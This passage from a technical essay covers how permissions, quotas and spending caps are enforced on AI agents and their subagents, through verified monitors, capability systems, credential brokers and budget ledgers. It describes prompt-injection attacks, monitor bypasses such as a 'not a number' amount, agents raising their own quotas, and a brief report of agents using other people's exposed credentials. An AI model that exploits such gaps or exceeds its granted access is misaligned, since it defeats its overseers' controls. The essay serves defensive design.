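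3. If every check succeeds, the core deducts one use from each list. If the call needed a one-time approval, the core marks that approval as spent.
4. The Python layer sends the message. If sending fails, the core refunds nothing.

The proof uses the same kind of induction as for the spending cap to show that no sequence of calls can use a permission more times than its quota allows. It also shows that each one-time approval leads to at most one call, even if that call fails. If the directory later returns a different address for Alice, the core stops accepting either address for the rest of the task. None of this depends on how the agent chooses its calls.

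The quota theorem applies to each permission separately, so two permissions that each allow one deletion of the same file type together allow two deletions. *Agenra*'s quotas count uses, not dollars, and have no timed reset. To express its cap this way, the purchasing company could start a new task each morning that allows five payments of at most 100 dollars each. That would limit the day's spending to 500 dollars, but the monitor would refuse a single order for 150 dollars. The application would have to start each new task, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

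Several other components also remain trusted:

- The translation from the written policy to the core's rules is Python code. If it turned a quota of one into two, the core would enforce two.
- The transport between Python and Lean must deliver the same arguments that the agent's call contains.
- The dispatch code must run exactly the call that the core approved, and nothing after a refusal.
- Each tool must do only what its declaration says. In one test, a batch tool performed more deletions than its declaration listed, and the monitor let an undeclared deletion through.

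The guarantees also depend on the Lean compiler and runtime working correctly. *Agenra* relies on Python's own objects to keep the agent away from the policy, but acknowledges that they don't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own programs therefore has to run in a separate process, inside a sandbox that the proofs don't cover.

The proofs assume one call at a time. A lock holds back the next call until the core has processed the previous result, so two calls can't both be approved against the same total. But the lock also makes subagents wait for one another. If ten of them each call a tool that takes two seconds, the last one finishes after 20 seconds instead of two. Checking adds little time. In local tests, workflows of three to five calls took between 1.27 and 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core, about twice as long as with a version written entirely in Python.

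*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes a weaker assumption, that the monitor decides one request at a time, so a system with parallel calls has to put them in some order. Its proofs, about 31,600 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, rest on seven assumptions about deployment. One is that attackers can't write to the sources the monitor trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't be a trusted source.

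### What such a proof is worth

Critics can object that a proof about the core doesn't cover the code around it, where an attacker would look first. *Agenra*'s own tests partly support this objection. The paper compared its guard with a simpler one written by hand for the same task. Under a fixed set of attacks, an unguarded agent based on the Qwen model sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 trials, and either guard reduced this to zero. In a later replay of calls recorded during the trials, *Agenra*'s original policy admitted five that the handwritten guard refused. The policy had no rule about which tool must produce the message, so the core correctly enforced an incomplete policy. A new rule blocked all five calls and still allowed the six legitimate ways of delivering the report.

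Verification reduces how much people have to trust without proof. A reviewer who accepts the theorem no longer needs to search the core for a sequence of calls, failures and approvals that uses the same permission twice. Testing is poor at finding such sequences because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. In *Agenra*'s report example, an exhaustive search visited 66,575 states for sequences of up to six events and 12.3 million for up to eight.

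The reply holds if the remaining trusted code is smaller and easier to check than the code the proof replaced. A Python layer with a full language runtime isn't small by Anderson's standard. For one counter and one cap, a short program that an engineer can read in full may be almost as good as a proof. Proof is more useful when quotas, approvals and data labels interact, but engineers must still check the surrounding assumptions, as Sistla and colleagues had to do with Tether's tracing.

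### Who may change the rules

A company must sometimes change its rules, because suppliers close and prices rise. Whoever can change a rule can exceed any limit it sets, so neither the agent nor any account it can use should have that power. As with O'Hara's file, the agent also mustn't control who has that power, so it mustn't be able to appoint a new administrator.

In Codex, users choose their settings in one file, and administrators set requirements in another. In *Running Codex safely*, the requirements allow only two modes, both of which keep the sandbox on. OpenAI's *Permissions* adds that once administrators list the permission profiles users may select, Codex denies all others, including built-in ones. These limits are protected only if the agent can't write to the administrators' file.

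Companies that keep their rules in a code repository change an agent's limits the same way they change code. *Agenra* cites an open-source application builder whose developers raised an agent's quota of free messages from five to ten in one ordinary code change. A programming agent could write such a change in seconds, and if it could also approve and merge the change, it could set its own quota.

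An agent can safely suggest changes if the monitor treats its suggestions as requests with no force of their own. At the purchasing company, an update could work like this:

1. The agent, or anyone else, files a proposed rule.
2. An administrator reviews it on a machine the agent can't reach and signs it with a key stored there.
3. The monitor checks the signature and accepts the rule only if its version number is higher than the current one.
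4. The monitor installs the rule between two payments and keeps the day's total.

The version number prevents the agent from resubmitting an old, validly signed rule that had a higher cap. Updates must also preserve the total, because resetting it would allow the agent another 500 dollars. Updates to the monitor's code need the same checks, since new code can ignore any rule.

Reviewing a proposed rule is harder than it looks, because a change that seems harmless can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. The monitor charges each deletion to the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

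*Agenra* can check a revision for the first kind of damage. Write Adm(P) for the set of call sequences that the monitor admits under policy P. A revision P′ preserves existing work if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

An untrusted program proposes an argument that a revision preserves existing work, and the Lean core checks the argument, so a faulty argument can't get a revision certified. Of 51 test revisions written for the paper, the core certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. It is unknown how often the core would certify revisions made in practice.

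A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending Alice's report from one to two preserves every existing workflow but also allows a second message. To guarantee that a revision adds no authority, the company must check the reverse inclusion, Adm(P′) ⊆ Adm(P). It could install revisions with that property automatically, since they can only tighten the limit, and require a signature for the rest. An attacker who controlled the automatic route could then block purchases but not increase them.

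Revisions that loosen a limit could also require two keys held by different people, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. If the agent gained control of one administrator's machine, it still couldn't raise the cap without the other key. This protection is lost if both administrators keep their keys in the same password store.

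## What do least-privilege and capability-based designs guarantee?

Even a monitor that the agent can't alter enforces only the permissions someone has written down, so if those are broad, it will allow a great deal of harm. The purchasing company therefore wants its agent to hold only the permissions it needs, even as the agent installs tools and starts subagents. How easily permissions spread depends partly on how the system records them.

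### Access lists and capabilities

An access control list stores one column of the access matrix. The list for the company's order file, for example, names everyone who may read or change it. A capability system stores the rows, so each program holds its own collection of capabilities. In *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn and gives the classical definition of a capability as a pair made up of an object's name and the rights over that object.

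*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two methods differ in how the matrix changes and how programs use it. Many people have taken them to be equivalent because the rows and columns contain the same information.

With an access list, a program names the object it wants, and the system looks up whether the program's user may access it. The program doesn't select which of its permissions to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority and compare it to a door that opens by itself for the right people. In an object-capability system, the kind they defend, a program must present a specific capability, which identifies the object and grants the right to use it.

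An access list also has to name its subjects, so administrators usually choose subjects that rarely change, such as user accounts. A short-lived subagent then runs under its parent's account, with all its parent's permissions. A capability system can treat every running program as a separate subject, so the harness could give the subagent only the capability to read one price list.

Capabilities must be unforgeable, meaning that no program can make one by guessing or writing down its contents. An operating system can ensure this by keeping capabilities in its own memory and letting programs refer to them by number. When a program uses the number 3, it refers to its own third capability, so the number doesn't give any other program access to that capability. A holder can attenuate a capability before passing it on, for instance by removing the right to write, but can't add rights.

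### Why capabilities limit growth

Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, lists the only ways a program can get a capability. The program can have it from the start, create the object it refers to, or receive it from a holder, including the program's own creator. A holder can pass a capability on only if it also has a capability to the recipient.

These rules limit how far permissions can spread. Suppose no capability crosses the boundary of some group of programs and objects, in either direction. Creating an object doesn't change this, because only the creator has a capability to the new object. Transferring a capability doesn't change it either, because the sender must already have capabilities to both the recipient and the object, so all three are on the same side of the boundary. By induction, no capability ever crosses the boundary.

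Let U₀ be the set of all (object, right) pairs that the group's members hold at the start, and let Uₙ be the pairs they hold over those same objects after n steps. Each transfer copies or weakens an existing pair, so

Uₙ ⊆ U₀ for every n.

The bound holds no matter how many subagents the agent starts or how capable its model is. As in the take-grant model, newly created programs can't connect two groups that weren't already connected.

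However, U₀ covers the whole group. If the purchasing agent can send requests to the payment program, both are in the same group, and so is the bank key. The bound alone doesn't stop the payment program from giving the agent the key. The program's code prevents this, because it uses the key for approved payments and never passes it on.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, argue that earlier analyses overlooked this kind of control because they considered only the arrangement of the access graph, which led researchers to "prove" that capability systems can't enforce some basic policies, including revocation. Miller and colleagues describe how to revoke access with a small program called a forwarder, a method that dates from 1974. The company gives the agent a capability to the forwarder, which relays requests to the payment program. When the company stops the forwarder, the agent's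 capability and any copies it gave to subagents stop working.

Sewell and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved a bound of this kind for a working kernel. seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, in which programs use memory and communicate only through capabilities. The proof starts from a policy that assigns each component a label and states what authority components with one label may have over those with another. It establishes two properties:

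- **Authority confinement.** If the capabilities in the system fit the policy at the start, no sequence of system calls by a restricted component can take them outside it.
- **Integrity.** A component can change only the parts of the system that the policy allows it to change.

A proof assistant checked the argument, and an earlier proof that the C code matches its specification extends the result to the code. The result holds only if the policy gives the restricted component no channel for passing capabilities to components with other labels. The proof also assumes that the compiler, start-up code, hand-written assembly and hardware work correctly, and that no untrusted device writes directly to memory.

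On such a kernel, an agent that had taken over its own compartment still couldn't change the monitor's counter. But the theorem covers only integrity, which limits what a component can change, so the agent could still learn secrets. The theorem also doesn't cover effects outside the machine, such as an office manager paying for something because the agent sent an e-mail.

### The confused deputy

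*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. As Miller and colleagues retell it, the compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. If a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the system allowed the write because it checked only the compiler's permissions.

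A deputy is a program that manages authority from more than one source, and a confused deputy uses that authority for the wrong party. The purchasing agent is a deputy because it spends the company's money on requests from staff and also reads messages from suppliers. Suppose an approved supplier sends an invoice for toner that nobody ordered. The agent is authorized to spend the company's money, even though the supplier has no right to it. If the agent pays, the payment passes the monitor's checks because the payee is approved and the total is under 500 dollars.

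In a capability-based design, each employee with a budget could attach a spending capability to her request, limited to paying the stationer at most 80 dollars. The agent would pay with that capability and have no spending power of its own. An unsolicited invoice would arrive without a spending capability.

This makes confusion less likely but doesn't eliminate it. The agent might still pay for the toner with the capability that came with an order for paper. Miller and colleagues point out that a deputy must keep each authority tied to its purpose. A language model would track that tie in the same text that includes the supplier's invoice. It is safer for the payment program to enforce the tie by accepting each capability only for the order it came with.

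Common agent software doesn't check by default whether the particular values in a tool call, such as the payee's account, are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none made this check by default. When a simulated compromised model tried to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, LangChain's default code carried out the change.

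Mellafe Zuvic built a monitor, ScopeGate, that compares such values with lists the operator keeps out of the model's reach. It blocked all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test suite and all 29 from a model that could learn from earlier refusals. It allowed all 10 harmless calls. These tests are small and measure resistance only to the attacks that were tried.

The fixed suite had exposed a bug in an earlier version. An attacker could submit "not a number" as the amount. Every size comparison with this special value is false, so a check that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets it through. The purchasing company's monitor would have the same bug if a programmer wrote its rule as "refuse if the sum exceeds 500" instead of "accept only if the sum is at most 500". ScopeGate's published algorithm keeps no running total, so it couldn't enforce a daily cap.

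### Permissions that follow the task

Writing a separate set of permissions for every purchase would take the company longer than making the purchase. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the permissions as a policy, which lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy, and the model proposes updates as the agent learns more about its task.

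Suppose an employee asks the agent to order what she listed in an e-mail. The initial policy allows the agent only to read that e-mail. The e-mail lists paper, so the model proposes allowing a payment to the stationer. When the stationer quotes 80 dollars, the model proposes limiting the payment to that amount.

Progent instead applies a new policy automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. This is the same condition under which the purchasing company could install tighter rules without a signature. A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, checks the condition. The limit of 80 dollars passes, but permission to pay the stationer needs approval. So does an update that removes one permission and adds another, even if the new policy allows fewer calls overall. Shi and colleagues use the term monotonic confinement for the resulting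 guarantee that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, whatever an attacker gets the model to propose.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. But in this test the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the result. The reduction reflects how well the model, GPT-4o, wrote policies. Most of it came from the initial policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker could have altered. With that policy alone, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

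In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), people write the policy. The model proposes each call and selects a purpose from a fixed list. If the policy allows the call, the system issues a new signed token for one kind of action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway checks the token again just before the tool runs.

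The system doesn't rely on the purpose the model selects, because an attacker can influence that choice. Like Chinaei's proxy, it also checks where sensitive values came from. It accepts a payee's account number from a stranger's invoice, however, if the user's request contains the same number. Other rules can require one step before another or prevent an agent from holding two dangerous permissions together.

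The table gives results without each defence and then with it. InjecAgent is another benchmark of injected instructions.

| Defence and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 73.61% → 59.64%, in a separate test by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
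| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agent's usefulness, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a lower completion rate in a separate test. Progent is a rival to their own system, but they tested it using its released code. They plausibly attribute the lower rate to policies written by a model, which often allow only the values that the model predicted and so block legitimate calls with other values.

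AgentCap's policy had gaps despite the two zeros. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used the same policy for both models on each benchmark, and some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy left a value unprotected or a source unlabelled. Those gaps were still there when they tested GPT-5.4, but no attack got through them. Each result comes from a single run. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with AgentCap than without it, a drop of 3.1 percentage points that could be chance.

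### New tools and old grants

An agent that can write its own tools or install other people's can soon do things that nobody listed when it started. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer on which agents run, that separates the tools an agent can call from the resources it may affect. In this runtime, adding to the actions the model can see never by itself expands the agent's authority over existing resources.

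The runtime achieves this by checking authority where an operation touches a resource, not where the agent calls a tool. If the purchasing agent writes a tool called "quick_pay", it can call the tool immediately, but the tool's payment request goes through the same check as any other. The check requires a capability for the resource, enough budget, and, if the task has a ceiling, an allowance in that ceiling. If the policy also requires human approval, that approval can't replace a missing capability.

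An agent does receive rights over objects it creates within the runtime, and the operator can grant more at any time. The rule also depends on a large trusted base, including the Python interpreter, the operating system and the programs that provide outside services. Some tool servers run as ordinary programs under the operator's own account, so the runtime relies on them to stay within their declared role. Zhang doesn't claim to provide a sandbox as strong as a kernel's.

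In the runtime's main tests, agents completed all 33 tasks safely, with no unauthorised effects and no false denials in 119 cases each. In smaller tests with a real language model, all 12 runs of the standard workflows were safe and completed the task. Zhang presents these results as describing one configuration, not as general rates.

Many tools run without this kind of separation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a related theorem for skills, which are add-ons that give agents new functions. If the environment enforces capability rules, no skill can gain authority beyond what its declared capabilities lead to. But the theorem doesn't apply to OpenClaw, which the paper describes as the largest open-source agent framework, because skills there run with all the agent's system privileges, including ones they never declared.

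Permissions can also accumulate because nobody revokes them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that needs to edit a second file for one part of its task. The agent usually keeps access to that file until the whole task ends.

His monitor, PORTICO, attaches each temporary grant to an episode:

1. The agent asks for access, and the monitor compares the request with rules that someone wrote before the task began. The agent's own explanation can't create a new rule.
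2. If a rule applies, the monitor gives the agent a handle that covers one resource and one kind of effect.
3. A trusted event, such as the tests passing, ends the episode. The monitor removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any later attempt to use it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a monitor that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Agents completed the same tasks with both, so withdrawing access didn't reduce task success in these tests. PORTICO then rejected all 10 attempts to reuse expired access, while the other monitor allowed all 10. These attempts were built into the test, so the results don't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

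The guarantee requires every tool call to pass through the monitor, which must process the closing event before the agent's next call. If calls run in parallel, the monitor must check the handle again immediately before each call takes effect. Withdrawing access to a confidential price list prevents the agent from opening it again, but the agent can still tell a supplier the prices it has already read.

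### Choosing permissions and approving new ones

Least privilege requires someone to know what the job needs, and it is easy to allow too much or too little. AgentCap's analysis program found that a customer-service policy never let any agent delete a customer's record, because two rules contradicted each other. Someone will complain when a policy allows too little, as with a supplier missing from the approved list, but nobody complains about an unnecessary permission.

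*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on its policies being correct, even though people can easily get them wrong. It adds that an attacker's text in a tool result might lead the update mechanism to loosen the policies. Progent's solver keeps this from going unnoticed, but someone still has to recognise a bad request.

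Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro stress that least authority must include enough authority to do the job, at the right time. They warn that adding authority piece by piece can overwhelm the user with security dialogs. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Shi and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval. At that rate, a company whose agents generate 1,000 updates a day would still have to judge 60 policy expansions daily. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject malicious recipients.

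An attacker who can send many requests is more likely to get one past a tired reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly approves each malicious request with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n is approved is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 5 per cent, this is about 14 per cent for three requests and 64 per cent for 20. A system should therefore limit how often an agent can request approval.

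AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call and, with default settings, isolates the agent after three refusals in a row. An attacker who can provoke three consecutive refusals can therefore stop the agent's work. For purchasing, stopping the agent is usually better than letting the attacker keep trying.

PORTICO reduces the number of decisions by having people write the rules for temporary access beforehand. The company could likewise write a rule that lets the agent get a spending capability for any listed supplier once an employee has placed an order. Nobody would need to approve each purchase, and requests outside the rule would be rare enough to deserve attention. Whoever writes the rule still has to foresee the legitimate exceptions.

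### Boebert's objection

In 1984, Boebert argued that an ordinary capability system can't keep secrets from moving to less trusted programs. Miller and colleagues reconstruct his argument with two users, Alice, who has low clearance, and Bob, who has high clearance. Bob may read secret and ordinary memory but write only to secret memory, so that he can't copy secrets to where Alice can read them.

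Alice has a capability to write to ordinary memory, and she stores that capability in ordinary memory. Bob is allowed to read this memory, so he takes the capability and can use it to copy secrets to where Alice reads them. The rule fails even though neither of them forged a capability or read anything forbidden.

Miller and colleagues reply that the argument treats capabilities as data. Most capability systems have separate operations for reading data and for fetching capabilities. Bob then gets a capability to read everything Alice wrote in ordinary memory, but he can't obtain her right to write because he has no capability to fetch capabilities from that memory. Shapiro, one of Miller's co-authors, had already proved with a colleague in 2000 that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce such rules.

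The reply concedes that Boebert's argument is valid wherever a system can't distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. This is normal on the internet. A password or an access key is a string of characters that anyone can copy. So is a web key, which is a web address containing a secret that gives access to whoever has the link.

Once an access key is in a language model's context, the model can put that key in an e-mail, a file or a web form, and a monitor may be unable to distinguish it from an order number. The rule that a sender needs a capability to the recipient then no longer limits where the key can go, because the key can pass through any channel that carries text.

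### Keeping credentials with a broker

A credential broker is a program that stores credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf, as the payment program does with the bank key. It restores the separation between data and capabilities by giving the agent only a handle, such as "stationery budget".

1. The agent sends the broker a request with the handle.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether the request fits the rules for that handle.
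3. It adds the real credential and forwards the request to the service.
4. It removes any credentials from the reply before returning it to the agent.

The agent can write its handle in an e-mail, but a stranger who reads it cannot use the handle, because the broker accepts it only from that agent. Similarly, AgentCap's tokens are text that someone could copy, but the gateway checks which agent presents each token. PORTICO's handles refer to records on the monitor's side and work only for one task and one episode.

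The broker must hold the only copy of the credential that the agent could find, and the agent's machine must have no other route to the service. A broker doesn't protect credentials it never held. The publicly exposed credentials that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 belonged to other people, so only limiting the agents' connections could have kept them out of those accounts.

Outside services can also issue new authority. The bound Uₙ ⊆ U₀ assumes that no capability crosses the group's boundary, but an agent with internet access can contact any service that will respond to it. To apply the bound, the company would have to count all those services as part of the group. U₀ would then include every account that any of them might offer, making it too large to be a useful limit.

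A broker can narrow this gap by handling sign-ups itself. If a service returns the new key in a known field of its reply, the broker can store the key, give the agent a handle, and refuse requests that use the handle until someone has checked the new account. It can't do this reliably with services that send the key in an ordinary web page or e-mail. For those services, the company has to block sign-up at the network boundary or accept that the agent may obtain a key of its own.

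## How can permissions and spending limits hold across subagents?

Capability systems and brokers can limit which resources a group of agents may use, but they don't automatically limit how much the group spends. An agent can give its subagents copies of the same permission, but it has to divide a budget among them.

### Two rules for a tree of agents

An agent and its subagents form a tree, with the agent that a person started at the root. For an agent v, let Pᵥ be its permissions, Bᵥ its budget and xᵥ the money it spends itself. Two rules apply to every agent v and its children c₁, …, cₘ:

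- Each child's permissions lie within its parent's, so P꜀ ⊆ Pᵥ for every child c.
- The parent's own spending plus the budgets it lends never exceed its budget, so xᵥ + B₁ + … + Bₘ ≤ Bᵥ, where Bᵢ is the budget of child cᵢ.

Under a rule called attenuation, an agent can give a subagent only permissions that it has itself. If this rule holds every time an agent starts another, no agent in the tree can have a permission that the root lacks.

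The proof for spending works upwards from the agents that have no children. Let Tᵥ be the total spent by v and everything below it. We claim that Tᵥ ≤ Bᵥ. An agent without children spends only xᵥ, which is at most Bᵥ. For any other agent, suppose the claim is true of its children. Then

Tᵥ = xᵥ + T₁ + … + Tₘ ≤ xᵥ + B₁ + … + Bₘ ≤ Bᵥ.

By induction, the claim is true at the root, so the whole tree spends at most 500 dollars, however many agents it has. Each parent only has to track its own spending and loans.

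Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two earlier systems built on this idea. Agent Contracts requires the children's allocations to stay within the parent's. But it checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before its cost is known. Token Budgets, which documents 63 budget overruns in production, represents a budget as an object that a program can hand over but can't copy. This prevents two parts of one program from spending the same money, but it doesn't cover agents that run as separate programs and lose contact with each other.

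In Zhu and Wang's own system, a loan also has a label that fixes its purpose, recipient, kind of effect and expiry date. A child agent may narrow the label but not widen it. Money lent for paper therefore can't pay for toner, even if the child has enough left to buy it.

The induction assumes that a parent never takes back budget it has lent to a child. In practice, a parent will try to reclaim whatever its children didn't spend, and it may be unable to determine how much that is.

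### A payment that settles late

Suppose the purchasing agent lends 200 dollars to each of two subagents, A and B, and keeps 100. Each agent's harness has its own ledger, and the payment service checks only the credential. A sends a payment of 200 dollars and gets no reply. After a while the purchasing agent assumes that A has failed and takes back the 200 dollars it lent to A.

| Event | Parent can spend | Lent to A | B can spend | Recorded as spent | Actually paid |
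|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent makes the loans | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| A sends a payment and gets no reply | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent takes A's loan back | 300 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent spends 300 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| B spends 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| A's payment goes through | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 700 |

In every row, the three balances and the recorded spending add up to 500 dollars, so an auditor who had only the ledgers would find nothing wrong. Yet 700 dollars have left the company. The ledgers satisfy what Zhu and Wang call ledger conservation, which means that no entry creates money, but the payments violate effect conservation, which requires every real payment to have its own money set aside.

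Waiting longer before taking the money back doesn't solve the problem, because when the deadline passes, the parent still can't tell whether the payment never happened or its confirmation is late. Taking the money back is harmless if the payment never happened, but breaks the cap if it did.

Asking the supplier for a refund may recover the money, but the overspending has already happened. Zhu and Wang add that such a remedy can fail or cost money.

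### Keeping unresolved money unspendable

Their remedy is to leave A's 200 dollars unavailable until someone has proof of what happened to the payment. A payment goes through these steps:

1. A's ledger reserves the highest amount the payment could cost and records the payee, the purpose and a unique key.
2. The ledger moves that sum into quarantine and signs a permit for the payment, in one indivisible step.
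3. A sends the payment through a gateway, which checks the permit. If the same request arrives twice, the gateway returns its earlier answer instead of paying again.
4. If the gateway returns a signed receipt, the ledger records the actual price as spent and releases the rest. If it returns signed proof that the payment did not happen and never can, the ledger releases the whole sum. Otherwise the money stays in quarantine.

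An administrator can also retire the sum permanently, which closes the matter at the cost of never using that money again. The ledger then satisfies

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + retired = issued,

where "in transit" covers loans that one agent has sent and the other has not yet accepted.

In the example, the parent still has 100 dollars after the timeout and B has 200, while A's 200 are in quarantine. If the parent and B spend all they have and A's payment then goes through for the full 200, total spending is 500 dollars. If A's order turns out to cost 180, the ledger releases the remaining 20.

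Quarantine has to begin before the payment leaves the machine, for the same reason the purchasing company's monitor records a payment before releasing it.

Proving that a payment can never happen is harder than getting a receipt for one that did. The gateway first installs a fence, a rule that rejects any request from the old loan that it hasn't already accepted. It then checks that it never accepted the payment in question, because a payment accepted before the fence was installed may still go through.

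The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the gateway. It must be the only route to the payment service, be able to report what it accepted, and refuse any charge above the reserved maximum. If A reserves 80 dollars for an order and the supplier can then add 30 for delivery, the ledger is wrong by 30 dollars. A service that issues receipts but can't be queried about missing payments can still prevent unsafe refunds, though some money may stay locked forever. Zhu and Wang make no claim about what the company paid if the only evidence is the agent's own report, even if the ledger balances.

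A daily cap is harder to enforce because a payment that is unresolved at midnight may go through the next day. If the monitor counts it only against Monday's cap, up to 700 dollars could leave the bank on Tuesday in this example. That satisfies a rule based on when the monitor records spending. A company that wants to limit what leaves the bank each day should also subtract Monday's unresolved payments from Tuesday's allowance.

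Subagents can also count the same money twice when they combine their work. Suppose A hands its remaining 150 dollars to B, and both then report to a reviewing subagent that will take over the remaining money. If the reviewer adds an old statement from A to a current one from B, it counts the 150 dollars twice. Zhu and Wang allow loans to merge only if they are current and don't overlap, and they require the ledger to close the old loans in the same step. In a version of their model without these checks, four units of budget became eight.

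They tested the design with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a small model. With two units of budget and two agents, it explored 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When they changed the model to refund money after a timeout, the model checker quickly found the overspending. They also ran a prototype through ten cases of crashes, repeated messages and late payments, killing its processes nine times. A separate checker found no violation in these cases and flagged the version with timeout refunds.

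The tests were small and used neither a language model nor a real payment provider. The prototype also left out loans between separate ledgers and the merging of budgets, which only the model and the written proofs cover. The error that causes the overspending is simple enough to show up in a small model, so the tests are better evidence against timeout refunds than for any particular implementation of the fix.

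Quarantine also lets a hijacked subagent obstruct work by starting payments that never resolve, which locks up the money it was lent. It can't lock up more than that loan, which is a reason to keep loans small.

### One shared count or separate loans

The overspending in the example was possible only because the agents used separate ledgers. If all three had been required to pay through the company's payment program, which keeps a single total, the cap would have held. If the program had accepted A's payment before the reply was lost, the total would have been 200 dollars. The parent's 300 would have raised it to 500, and the program would have rejected B's payment. If A's request had arrived last instead, the program would have rejected A's payment. This works as long as the program never lowers its total because of a timeout.

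For a company whose agents all run in one place, keeping a single count of total spending is simpler than dividing the budget among agents, and it leaves less money unusable. Dividing 500 dollars equally among thirteen agents would give each about 38 dollars, so none could buy an 80-dollar box of paper, even if the other twelve bought nothing.

Loans are useful when agents must keep working without contact with the central program. Zhu and Wang prove that a shared, unassigned sum doesn't work in that situation. Suppose two subagents know that 80 dollars remain, and then they lose contact with each other. If each must be able to approve an 80-dollar purchase on its own, both may do so, because neither can find out what the other has done, and the company would spend 160 dollars. To prevent this, either somebody must assign the money to one of them in advance, or at least one of them must sometimes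 refuse a purchase.

The two methods can also work together. The parent lends each subagent an allowance so that none can use up the day's money, and the payment program enforces the overall cap. An error in the loans could then leave a subagent unable to buy paper, but it couldn't push the company's spending above 500 dollars.

### What L3M proves

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness developed at Amazon that applies both rules and proves parts of them in Lean, the language of *Agenra*'s core. Each agent has a grant that records what it may do, such as which websites it may contact and which agents it may write to. When an agent asks to start a subagent, the harness compares the requested grant with the agent's own and, if the requested grant is wider, refuses the request instead of trimming the grant.

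An agent also has a budget of "fuel", counted in model calls. It can lend fuel to its subagents, and the harness rejects any loan larger than the agent's remaining fuel. Fuel limits how long a group of agents can keep working, but a single call can request a purchase of any size, so the company would still need its dollar cap.

In L3M, a child of the root agent can have a permission that is missing from the root's written grant. Each agent may use certain files because they are its own. Its written grant doesn't list them, but the agent may share them with its children, whose grants do list them. A theorem that every agent's grant lies within the root's grant would therefore be false, even one level below the root. The child still can't use anything that the root couldn't use itself.

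For example, the purchasing agent might own an order folder and let a subagent read it. A program comparing the subagent's grant with the purchasing agent's written grant would report a violation. Eisenach and colleagues repair the theorem by adding to the root's grant the files and mail permissions that belong to each agent between the root and the descendant. Before anyone relies on a proof that permissions only shrink, it is worth checking whether its records include everything the agents may use.

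The repaired theorem still doesn't guarantee that a child always has less than its parent. An agent can later widen a grandchild's grant, and the harness checks that change against the agent making it. The grandchild may then be able to use a website that its parent can't. The grandchild's grant stays within the root's extended grant unless a person has widened a grant by hand, which the theorem doesn't cover.

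L3M's budget theorem covers one batch of loans. If a parent with limit L lends b₁, …, bₘ in one batch and has r left to use, then

b₁ + … + bₘ + r ≤ L.

Loans of 200 dollars each to A and B, with 100 left over, satisfy this inequality when the limit is 500. Suppose A spends 150 dollars and finishes, and a faulty program returns all 200 to the parent instead of the remaining 50. The parent appears to have 300 dollars and can lend them in a new batch that again satisfies the inequality. Counting B's 200 and the 150 A has already spent, the group's total spending could reach 650 dollars. Nothing suggests that L3M contains this error, but the theorem wouldn't rule it out. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that covering a whole run would require a further proof about later loans and returns.

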